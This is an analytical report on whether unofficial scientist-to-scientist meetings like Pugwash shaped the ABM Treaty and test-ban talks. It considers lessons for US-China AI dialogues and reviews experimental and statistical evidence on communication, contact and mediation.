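In the 1960s, American scientists tried to convince Soviet colleagues that defending cities against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned missile defenses covering either country's whole territory. This episode is probably the best case for the view that unofficial meetings can restrain rival states.

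Most of the persuading happened at the Pugwash Conferences or at smaller meetings that grew out of them. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein among others, which called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). They attended by invitation only, and nobody could quote them afterwards.

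### What one case can show

A well-documented case can show how a meeting might influence a government. Historians can check whether a Soviet scientist changed his mind after a meeting, whether he then spoke to someone with power, and whether the government changed its position afterwards. Political scientists call this method process tracing. It cannot show how often meetings have such effects.

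The ABM case is famous because it ended in a treaty. If dialogues had no effect, but governments happened to sign an agreement on the subject of one dialogue in ten, someone who looked at 40 dialogues would find four apparent successes, each with participants who believed they had helped. This problem matters less to a charity that wants to know how much good a dialogue can do at best, since one large success might make up for many failures. But the charity still needs to know how rare the successes are.

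In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes his plan for a larger study comparing issues where foreign networks were active with issues where they were not, including cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate. His 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*, follows scientists' and physicians' networks from Khrushchev to Gorbachev and concludes that they mattered, although many observers had thought their influence negligible. The design is better than relying on a single success story, but it still covers only one country and a handful of leaders.

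The archives are sparse. Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle sensitive matters in person or by telephone, partly because they expected spies, and their committee's minutes are often little more than a list of topics. Governments still keep many of their nuclear papers secret. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that a conversation never took place, but it also lets enthusiasts assume, without evidence, that one did.

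### The argument against defence

Soviet engineers had shot down a missile in a test in 1961, and the government was building a defensive system around Moscow. Most Soviet officials thought the system was obviously worth building because it would save lives. Soviet generals also planned to strike first if an American attack seemed certain, and the system would help defend against whatever missiles the Americans had left.

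American opposition to such defences came partly from secret government studies. *The emergence of cooperation* quotes Jerome Wiesner, who ran the staff of one such study and later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The work convinced him that no amount of government spending could really protect the American people in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it.

Suppose two countries each have 500 single-warhead missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 90 warheads. Its rival can restore the old threat by building 90 more missiles, which may well cost less than the defence. If the rival is unsure how good the defence is, it may build 200 to be safe. Both countries have then spent a great deal of money, and neither is better protected.

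A crisis would also be more dangerous. If the defended country waits for an attack, 410 of the 500 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 400 missiles on the ground, its rival can fire only 100 in reply, and 10 get through. A frightened leader might think the country could survive 10. The rival's leader can work this out too, and so has a reason to fire even sooner.

### Persuading the Soviet scientists

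In September 1963 Pugwash met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. Soviet delegates proposed that each side keep a few long-range missiles, along with missile defences for its cities, until late in the disarmament process. The idea of defending cities startled some of the Americans, who tried to explain why it would make things worse. Matthew Meselson, a biologist in another working group, wrote to the physicist Freeman Dyson that he had heard the arguments "made little impression" (Dyson and Meselson 1963).

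Meselson then wrote a short paper on the danger and showed it to Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion. Artsimovich was delighted. He said everyone would see the point immediately in a world of pure scientists, but people want to protect their homes and families, so it is hard to talk them out of spending money on missile defences.

These letters were written within weeks of the conference, and they complicate the usual story that Americans taught the Soviets to think about deterrence. Artsimovich seems to have understood the argument at once and doubted only whether anyone could persuade others to accept it. Dyson had the same doubt. He thought an agreement to forgo defences was desirable but impossible, and preferred to tell both sides that they need not fear what the other was building.

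A few months later, at a meeting in India, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and two colleagues who had held senior posts in Washington presented a paper against defending cities. They showed it to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. Gell-Mann recalled in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that at breakfast the next morning Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the delegation and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, called the paper "completely crazy". Millionshchikov said that if the Soviet government left its people undefended, it would not get a single vote at the next election, and the Americans tried not to laugh too loudly.

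In another recording for Web of Stories, an online archive of filmed memoirs, Gell-Mann recalled attending a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow, some months after the Indian meeting. Millionshchikov, who was not taking part in the conference, sat down at his table in the cafeteria and reminded him of the paper. "Well, it's not so crazy," he said, and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann supposed that Millionshchikov had made the trip only to tell him that.

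Millionshchikov had met other Americans informally in the meantime. According to Evangelista, two scientists who knew him before and after thought those talks had made him sympathetic. This is the best direct evidence that contact changed the views of an important Soviet figure. But it rests on Americans' memories, and Gell-Mann was speaking in 1997, more than thirty years later. The story also doesn't explain why Millionshchikov came to Dubna. He may have changed his mind, or his superiors may have told him to signal interest, in which case the government was already shifting for its own reasons.

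The large conferences were not well suited to this kind of persuasion. Kubbig (1996) argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* that scientists needed smaller and more effective forms of contact, such as a US-Soviet study group first suggested at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. The physicist von Hippel (2013) recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists also went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

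### From the scientists to the treaty

The Soviet participants were well placed to pass on what they heard. Western governments often distrusted their own Pugwash scientists, whereas the Soviet state picked its delegates for their reliability, and the senior ones had direct links to the Kremlin. Evangelista calls this the paradox of state strength, in which a dictatorship listens to few people but those few can have a great deal of influence.

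Soviet leaders also followed the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a military member of his own delegation argued against them. Their disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of Doty's group that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the leaders.

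Historians have nevertheless found very little evidence that any scientist argued against missile defence to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, or his colleagues. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government, but if they did, it took years. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, about three years after the conversation at Dubna, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack immoral.

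The idea had also been spreading through Washington. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann says that Doty and others talked to fairly senior officials and that it "caught hold a little bit in both governments". He blames the later delay on the war in South East Asia and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Formal talks began in late 1969. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, and the two governments reduced this to one each in 1974.

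### Other explanations

Soviet leaders may simply have decided that missile defence did not work. It was expensive, some of their projects had failed, and internal assessments had become pessimistic. If so, they would have lost little by giving it up, and Brezhnev would have gained a success in relations with the United States, which he wanted anyway. But Evangelista thinks many people in the Soviet government were still hopeful about the technology. The surviving evidence is inconclusive.

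Soviet officials also heard the scientists' argument against missile defence from other sources. By 1967 McNamara was making it himself, with the authority of the American government. Soviet negotiators later talked about missile defence in much the same terms, but they may have been using the Americans' language only to show that they wanted a deal.

Official bargaining offers a rival explanation that is harder to reconcile with the Pugwash story. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that the Soviet Union wanted to limit American missile defences because they were technologically advanced. President Nixon wanted a missile defence system to trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. The Senate approved the money by a single vote in August 1969, which showed him that Congress might not pay for much more. By late 1970 the war in Vietnam was going badly, his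 approach to China had stalled and he needed a success somewhere. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with some limits on offensive missiles.

A Soviet marshal could have supported that bargain without being persuaded that missile defences were destabilising. Even if he thought highly of them, he could have supported it because it stopped the Americans from building better ones.

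Later events give some support to both accounts. After President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the 1960s that such defences were futile and harmful, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The argument had evidently lasted among scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, who chaired the committee, goes further in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (1989), claiming that Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders to play down work on missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s.

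The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. By then, the Soviet Union and the United States had swapped positions on missile defence. Nazarkin (2024), a former Soviet negotiator, describes this in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* as a complete reversal over the twenty years after 1964. A cynical explanation is that each government opposed missile defence when the other was ahead.

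### How much credit Pugwash deserves

The ABM case supports some claims about Pugwash much better than others.

| Claim | Support from the ABM case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants work out new policies together | None | The Americans arrived with their argument already made |
| Dialogue changes participants' opinions | Strong | Millionshchikov's reversal within months |
| They would not have changed their opinions otherwise | Weak | There was little other contact, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and reflection |
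| Participants' advice changes government policy | Weak | They had access at the right time, but left almost no record of what they advised |
| Dialogue shares information and builds relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Governments did not use Pugwash to reveal their plans for missile defence, but scientists came to trust one another |
| Participants promote solutions that both governments can accept | Weak | Both accepted limits, but each had other reasons to |

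Most of the strong evidence is about the participants themselves. Friendships between Soviets and Americans helped because a Soviet physicist was more willing to believe that arms limits would be good for his own country when he heard it from an American he knew. The friendships probably did not make Soviet or American officials trust each other more.

Suppose there is an even chance that Soviet leaders had given up on missile defence for technical reasons and would have signed the treaty anyway, and an even chance that they were still hopeful about it and signed because of the scientists. Those odds are too weak to justify calling the treaty a triumph for Pugwash. Leaders who were already inclined to sign may have needed little or no persuasion.

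A narrower claim about Pugwash is easier to defend. The official talks might well have produced some treaty without it, because the Americans could have proposed limits and the Soviets could have accepted them as part of a trade. Soviet scientists may have been necessary only for their government to want extensive limits and propose them itself. If there is a 50% chance that they were, and a 70% chance that they needed the meetings to form their view, there is a 35% chance that Pugwash made this difference. That would still be remarkable value for a few conferences a year, provided that the treaty did some good.

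### What happened to the arms race

The ABM Treaty came with a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. By Cameron's figures, it allowed the United States 1,056 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Nixon administration expected to stay ahead by fitting missiles with about 3,200 warheads that could each hit a separate target. It also kept working on a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber, partly to win over conservatives and the Defense Department. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly.

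American officials had defended multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed that reason, but they kept fitting the warheads. In 1985 Thomas Schelling, an economist who had done much to invent the theory of arms control, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued about numbers while the race in technology continued.

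The treaty probably did not prevent many missile defences either. The Soviet government had become pessimistic about them by 1972, and the United States had no plan to protect its cities against a full Soviet attack. The scientists could not have known this in 1964, when both countries were working hard on missile defence, so their proposal was sensible at the time.

The treaty's main benefits were probably diplomatic. Together with the freeze on launchers, it was the first agreement between the two countries to limit their nuclear arsenals, and it made later ones easier to negotiate. Each government could also see that the other had accepted, at least in public, that neither could escape retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller attacks. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons as his answer,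 a response the Americans at Dubrovnik might have predicted.

### Seismographs and the test ban

Scientists played a more practical part in the negotiations over nuclear tests, because the governments disagreed about something that could be measured. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree about underground ones, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies.

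At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a way to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Each country would host sealed automatic seismographs, soon known as "black boxes", and hand over the recordings without letting foreigners move freely around the country. Khrushchev took up the idea that December, offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans asked for seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground, so it did not require the seismographs.

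Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who credits Pugwash with ideas that shaped this treaty. The black boxes may have eased the deadlock by giving Khrushchev a respectable way to accept some monitoring on Soviet soil. But he offered this two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and seismology plays no role in Cameron's explanation. In his account, Khrushchev had found that confrontation did not work, and both governments wanted to make it harder for West Germany to build a bomb.

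In 1986 scientists installed seismographs. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. American officials refused, saying that a halt could not be verified and that they needed to test new warheads. They also said the Soviet Union was giving up little, since it had just finished deploying a new generation of its own warheads. In terms of Kydd's model of reassurance, they thought an untrustworthy state could have made the gesture just as easily.

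Von Hippel met Velikhov, by then one of Gorbachev's advisers, at a conference in Copenhagen that October. Velikhov suggested that a private organisation might verify the halt if the American government would not. After a workshop in Moscow the following May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July the Council's seismologists had set up the first of three stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

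The project's speed mattered. When Gorbachev had Velikhov explain it to the Politburo, many members disliked letting foreigners in when the Americans were offering nothing in return. Gorbachev wondered afterwards whether to let the project go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

The stations mattered more because the Soviet Union had allowed them than because of what they measured. Western instruments were already very good. Von Hippel had shown Gorbachev a 1979 recording in which a Norwegian array detected a 500-ton chemical explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake elsewhere. Before the stations, the Americans had no sign that the Soviet Union would accept foreigners with instruments at its most secret sites. The House of Representatives then voted for a joint one-year halt if the Soviet Union accepted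 inspections on its soil.

The Reagan administration still refused to stop testing, and Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990. The last American one came in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Congress had attached a moratorium to a spending bill that President Bush did not want to veto. The monitoring made it harder to argue that nobody could verify a ban, but an administration that wanted new warheads had other reasons to continue testing.

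The same people also corrected an exaggerated fear. In 1985 the Pentagon had published an ominous drawing of a Soviet laser installation for missile defence at Sary Shagan. Velikhov proposed in 1987 to let Americans visit the site and got permission in 1989. The visitors found lasers with outputs of about 100 watts and 20,000 watts, while the United States was testing one of about a million watts. An American weapons expert who saw the pictures called the Soviet lasers "toys". The Soviet government allowed the visit only once it had little left to hide and relations had improved, so the visit came too late to calm the fear when it was strongest.

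### The germ weapons that scientists missed

Pugwash scientists worked on biological weapons too. At Dubrovnik in 1963, a Czechoslovak delegate, Ivan Málek, proposed that a group of small countries on both sides of the Cold War renounce them, and thought his government might accept inspections. In 1972, the same year as the ABM Treaty, governments signed a convention banning biological weapons everywhere. Two Pugwash scientists, Martin Kaplan and Julian Perry Robinson, later suggested that the organisation had helped bring about the convention.

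The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union hid much of its enormous illegal programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet scientists' access to leaders, so important to the hopeful account of the ABM Treaty, also helped the weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a distinguished biochemist who became a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, as Millionshchikov had been, helped persuade Brezhnev to apply the new genetics to weapons.

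Western scientists who knew the Soviet Union well did not discover its biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had been talking to Soviet colleagues since the Dubrovnik meeting, considered that explanation plausible in the 1980s. To his credit, once Russia let him in, he led the investigation that showed it was false.

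Friendly contact between scientists is unlikely to reveal secrets that they do not know or dare not tell. Missile defences were harder to hide because they needed enormous radars, and American intelligence found the radar at Krasnoyarsk without help from Soviet scientists.

### Whose meetings were they?

Governments had their own uses for Pugwash from the beginning. Soviet leaders hoped that the early conferences would spread their propaganda, and Soviet scientists needed permission to attend. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, proposed a meeting in Geneva to sort out technical disagreements in the test-ban talks. *The paradox of state strength* draws on party papers showing that the president of the Soviet Academy asked the Central Committee whether he could send a delegation, and that the party Secretariat took up the request in February. Scientists from Communist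 countries received instructions before conferences and reported back afterward.

Western governments were suspicious of Pugwash at first but later became interested in it. After the Moscow conference of 1960, Washington and London began to send people they trusted, and Henry Kissinger and Wiesner were among those who attended. Pugwash's leaders were aware of this interest. They broke with Eaton, their first patron, because his friendship with Khrushchev was embarrassing the Americans. Kraft and Sachse find that delegates postured along national lines throughout, especially during crises, although the leaders liked to say that scientists could put aside national loyalties for a few days.

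The meetings could still be useful when a government instructed its delegates, because it would probably read their reports and could learn of new ideas from them, whether or not it intended to. But this control makes friendly statements by Soviet delegates weaker evidence of what they believed, and it means that the meetings depended on governments' willingness to allow them.

### What carries over to AI

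Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success to a subject that was just becoming important, lasting networks, and a deliberate search for common interests. Access to leaders also seems to have been essential. Some of these conditions hold for AI.

Lasting membership is the easiest feature of the Cold War meetings to reproduce. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has already lasted roughly as long as the period between the Dubrovnik meeting and the ABM Treaty. Participants on both sides also brief their governments, so in principle the dialogue has good access to policymakers.

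But access to governments is less useful when governments do not build the technology. Brezhnev could stop a Soviet missile defence because the state owned all of it, while private companies build the leading AI models in both countries. If a dialogue convinced an American official that some kind of model was too dangerous, the official would still have to persuade the companies or find a law that compelled them. A company can, however, adopt a safer practice without waiting for a treaty, whereas only a government could limit a missile defence.

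The timing looks less favourable for limits on AI than it was for limits on missile defence. The two superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences in 1972, when neither had one that worked well. AI works and earns a great deal of money, and each government expects it to bring military advantages. Scientists who want to repeat that success would do better to seek limits on particular military uses of AI that generals on both sides already consider unreliable than on AI in general.

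AI differs most from nuclear weapons and missile defences in how hard it is to observe. Satellites could photograph missile-defence radars, which took years to build, and seismographs can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Nothing outside a data centre shows what its computers are doing. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, which the people who make vaccines could develop in the same kind of laboratory. Someone would have to invent an equivalent of the seismograph before a ban on AI could be checked the way a test ban can. American and Soviet scientists were good at that sort of joint work. At Yalta in 1989 they tested ways of detecting a nuclear warhead on board a Soviet cruiser, and equipment on a Soviet helicopter could detect it from up to 70 metres away.

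Pugwash was also useful because Soviet and American scientists in 1957 had almost no other way to talk about nuclear strategy, so they could learn a great deal in a few days together. AI researchers in China and the United States read each other's papers all the time, so they will learn less that is new from a new dialogue about the technical risks of AI. They may still learn what the other government fears, which researchers do not usually publish.

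## Experiments and statistical studies of meetings, communication and mediation

Nobody can observe whether the superpowers would still have signed the ABM Treaty without Pugwash. Experimenters can test the effect of talking on a small scale by randomly choosing who may talk and who must stay silent, then comparing what the two groups do. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them alike in almost everything except whether they could talk. But most participants are ordinary volunteers playing for small sums. Other researchers study real conferences and conflicts, where more is at stake but there is usually no random assignment.

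### Talking before a dilemma

A single month of the racing game described earlier is a prisoner's dilemma. In theory, talking beforehand should change nothing, since both states can promise restraint and still gain by racing. People who play such games in laboratories do not behave as the theory predicts. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results, especially the effect of talking.

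*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The average was d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. For face-to-face discussion d was 1.21, or 89%, and for written messages it was 0.46, or 68%. Talking helped more in large groups than in small ones, which suggests it may help less in a rivalry between two countries.

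Pairs can still gain a great deal from communicating. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) recruited 334 people in Amsterdam to play a prisoner's dilemma once with a stranger. Each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the other player earned nothing. The pairs differed in what they could do before choosing.

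| Before choosing, the pair could | Participants | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (they met only afterwards) | 56 | 21% |
| Look at each other in silence for 10 seconds | 98 | Slightly more than 21% |
| Talk for two minutes without making promises | 100 | 43% |
| Talk for two minutes about anything | 80 | 77% |

Seeing the other person's face had almost no effect on cooperation, so the benefit of talking does not come from humanizing the opponent. The study by He and colleagues attributes about 74% of the gain from free talk to people being better able to guess whether the other person will cooperate, since many will cooperate if they expect the other to. Promises help them guess because most people who made one kept it. The study attributes the remaining 26% to people's reluctance to break their word.

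Promises were surprisingly hard to identify, even in two-minute chats in the participants' own language about a choice between two options. Four assistants watched recordings, and all four agreed in only 41 of 74 cases on whether a participant had made a promise.

### Video, text and meeting in person

Organisers of unofficial dialogues strongly prefer to meet in person, which costs far more than a video call. Balliet's figures seem to support this preference, but they compare different experiments, and those that used written messages may have differed in other ways. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025) reviews 21 experiments that compared channels directly. Twelve compared text with meeting in person, but only five compared video with meeting in person, and two of those five were about cooperation.

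One of the two studies, by Rockmann and Northcraft in 2008, used an adapted "disarmament exercise". Groups cooperated about as much after talking by video as after meeting in person, and more than after exchanging text. In a second game, about a business dilemma, groups cooperated no more after video than after text, and less than after meeting in person. The video images refreshed only every three or four seconds, so modern equipment might have led to more cooperation in both games.

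In the other study, by Brosig and colleagues in 2003, groups of four played ten rounds in which each member could contribute to a common pot or leave that to the others. A ten-minute video call beforehand produced as much cooperation as a ten-minute meeting in person, and both produced more than an audio call. As in Amsterdam, letting people see each other but not talk did not increase cooperation.

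Text did worse mainly when someone could break an agreement. In a bargaining experiment that Walther describes, pairs agreed on an equal split about as often by text as by video, but players who moved second broke the agreement four times as often after text. In several of these experiments, people writing to each other were not allowed to say who they were, so anonymity may have caused the worse results. In one experiment on bargaining between buyers and sellers, participants knew each other's identities in every channel, and text did as well as a meeting. Delegates who email each other between sessions know whom they are writing to, so they may lose less by using text than the average result suggests.

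The channel also matters less when cheating can be punished. Bochet and colleagues (2006) found that groups cooperated more after meeting in person than after exchanging typed messages, but the difference was no longer significant once players could punish those who contributed too little. If two governments can detect and respond to a violation, as in the repeated game, it may not matter much whether their experts agreed the terms in person or by video.

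Meeting in person has a clearer advantage for coming up with ideas. Brucks and Levav (2022) asked pairs of engineers at a telecommunications company to think up products, either in person or by video. The video pairs produced fewer creative ideas in all five countries studied. In a laboratory version, the video pairs were better at choosing the best of their ideas, and a separate test found no difference in trust. Eye-tracking suggested that people on video stare at the screen, which narrows their attention.

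Grund and colleagues (2025) had pairs do two rounds of a creative task. In the second round, pairs that had met in person for at least one round did better than pairs that had used only video. The comparison is flawed because the laboratory pairs worked alongside other teams, while the video pairs worked at home. Still, the result suggests that participants in a dialogue could meet in person to look for new proposals and do much of the comparing and drafting by video. This would save money but leave some risk of eavesdropping, which Founders Pledge considers greater online.

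### Contact and prejudice

Some advocates of dialogue rely on older research about prejudice. According to contact theory, people from different groups who spend time together come to dislike each other's groups less. Researchers have tested this by, for example, assigning Black and white students to share dormitory rooms and later asking about their attitudes.

Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Pettigrew and Tropp, which found a modest average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. If both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average contact have below-average prejudice, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people with little prejudice may seek out contact. Better-measured studies tended to find larger effects, which counts in favour of the theory that contact reduces prejudice.

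In a stricter review in 2019, Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. Contact still usually reduced prejudice, but the effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and no study had tested its effect on those prejudices in adults over 25. Most delegates to talks on AI and security are well over 25, and many have spent decades forming a view of the other country.

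Founders Pledge does not rely on contact theory, although many organisers and funders do. It doubts that prejudice is a major cause of disputes between states, which also have real conflicts of interest. An American general who comes home from Beijing liking his hosts will still worry about Taiwan. If his colleagues think he has grown too fond of them, they may find his advice less persuasive.

### Meetings that lead to joint work

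Research on scientific meetings is more useful because it measures what people do afterwards. In 2012 Harvard Medical School offered grants of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend an evening event first. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 402 participants to 12 rooms over three nights. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

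Pairs of researchers who had been in the same room applied for a grant together 0.28% of the time, compared with 0.16% for pairs who had been in different rooms. This 75% increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis but only at the 10% level in others. The absolute increase is small. A room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, so about 1.7 pairs would apply together after a session instead of about 1.

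Every participant also received a booklet of everyone's posters and contact details. Pairs from different rooms could read about each other's ideas and write to each other, but they did so less productively than pairs who had shared a room. Talking in person evidently helped beyond what the booklet provided, even among scientists who worked a short bus ride apart. The effect was especially strong for pairs in the same clinical area.

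The other test came in 2012, when Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) estimated the effect using data on 17,467 academics and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among people whom an event affected with the change among people whom it did not. This removes any lasting difference between the groups and any trend they share. The cancellation made a person 16% less likely to write an article with someone else who would have attended. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported the loss as 76 papers.

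The storm's timing was close to random, since it did not depend on whether political scientists were already collaborating less. Campos and colleagues also found that collaborations formed at meetings that did take place led to more successful papers, especially when the team was new or its members worked in different places. Both conditions apply to Chinese and American scientists who have never worked together.

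These studies suggest that a meeting between AI scientists can start joint work, such as a shared test for dangerous models, that would not otherwise have happened. But the Harvard researchers and the political scientists were free to work with whomever they liked, and the Harvard applicants had funding available. A Chinese and an American researcher who want to work together after meeting at a dialogue may get no funding from either government and face objections from their employers' lawyers.

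### Mediation and international organisations

Only comparisons of real conflicts measure what governments do. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, made the first such comparison of official and unofficial mediation across a large number of cases. Official mediators tended to be the most effective, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources. Governments, unlike professors, can offer aid or threaten sanctions. Official and unofficial efforts together could be more effective than either alone.

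Founders Pledge reports that official and unofficial mediation together succeed 1.2 times as often as official mediation alone. For instance, if official mediators succeeded in 40% of cases, adding unofficial ones would raise this to 48%. Founders Pledge regards this as weak evidence, because many other things affect both who mediates and how a conflict ends.

This evidence is about mediation, in which a third party helps two sides settle a conflict, whereas most AI dialogues between Americans and Chinese have no mediator and no single conflict to settle. Böhmelt's results are most relevant to whether unofficial talks can replace official ones, and suggest that they cannot. *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011) argues that adding mediators helps only up to a point, and that mediators with a history of distrusting each other do worse.

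Networks might also restrain states without anyone mediating. Dorussen and Ward (2008), in *Inter Governmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace*, studied the network of ties that states form by joining the same international organisations. They argue that most of these organisations are too weak to keep the peace themselves, but give members ways to talk and to step in before a quarrel turns violent. Two states that share no organisation can still pass messages through a third state that shares one with each of them.

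Using data from the decades after the Second World War, Dorussen and Ward found that such indirect links matter and partly replace ordinary diplomatic ties. Organisations with no security role also had the effect, which is encouraging for scientific bodies. But if indirect links are a substitute, they should add least where direct ties are already good. The United States and China have direct ties through large embassies in each other's capitals and meetings between their presidents. Moreover, the members of these organisations are governments, so the result is weak evidence about networks of individual scientists.

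*Screening Out Risk*, a study of memberships in international organisations between 1951 and 2000, found that the more dangerous a state was to the security of others, the less likely it was to belong. Members may therefore fight less partly because the organisations kept the most dangerous states out. Similarly, the network of AI safety institutes began with the United States and friendly states but without China, so if its members never race recklessly against each other, that will be poor evidence that the network restrained them.

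### How a useless dialogue can look effective

Dialogues have the same problem, because they are easiest to arrange when relations are already improving. In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of rival states, relations are improving in 100 pairs, each with a 60% chance of reaching some agreement, and worsening in the other 100, each with a 10% chance. Dialogues have no effect in this example, but 80 of the improving pairs hold one and only 20 of the worsening pairs do.

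| Relations | Pairs with a dialogue | Agreements among them | Pairs without one | Agreements among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Worsening | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Improving pairs reach an agreement 60% of the time and worsening pairs 10% of the time, with or without a dialogue, so dialogues make no difference here. Overall, however, half of the pairs with a dialogue reach an agreement, compared with a fifth of the others. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that dialogues make agreement two and a half times as likely.

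In practice, nobody can measure perfectly whether relations are improving. Suppose a researcher uses a rating, perhaps based on official speeches, that is right 80% of the time. Among pairs rated as improving, those with a dialogue would reach agreement 57% of the time and those without one 35% of the time. Among pairs rated as worsening, the figures would be 35% and 13%. Adjusting for this rating would shrink the false advantage only from 30 percentage points to 22, even though the rating measures the right thing fairly well.

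Much less selection than this is enough to produce an advantage as small as 1.2. If 56 of the improving pairs, instead of 80, and 44 of the worsening pairs held a dialogue, there would be 38 agreements among the pairs with a dialogue and 32 among the rest, a ratio of about 1.2 even though the dialogues had no effect. Böhmelt used a statistical model that allows for differences between mediated conflicts and others. But even among mediated conflicts, unofficial mediators may tend to join in where both sides are already willing to talk.

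Selection can also hide a real benefit. A charity that wants to prevent wars may pay for dialogues where relations are worst. Suppose that a dialogue raises the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points for every pair, but that 80 of the worsening pairs hold one and only 20 of the improving pairs do. Then 30% of pairs with a dialogue would reach agreement, compared with 50% of pairs without one, so dialogues would look harmful. Because some organisers go where talking is easy and others where it is most urgent, it is hard to tell whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the benefit of dialogues.

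### From volunteers to delegates

The laboratory games don't have this problem, and they show large effects. But the volunteers in Amsterdam talked to the person who was about to make the choice, while a delegate to a dialogue talks to someone who will write a report for the decision-makers or their advisers. This weakens both mechanisms that He and colleagues found.

Recognition is the more important of the two. Suppose an American delegate becomes certain that her Chinese counterpart sincerely wants restraint. His government chose him, and even an untrustworthy government has good reason to send sincere people, because they are more convincing than liars. If it would do so almost as often as a trustworthy one, her discovery should raise her trust in the Chinese government only a little, as the friendly statement did in the earlier example. Reluctance to break a promise is no more help,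 because the ministry made no promise and can ignore what its delegate said at dinner, even though he may feel bound by it.

The experiments are in one respect a better guide to a meeting between two presidents than to one between their experts, because presidents, like the volunteers, make the choice themselves. But the volunteers played for small sums and, unlike presidents, did not have to answer to a parliament, party or army.

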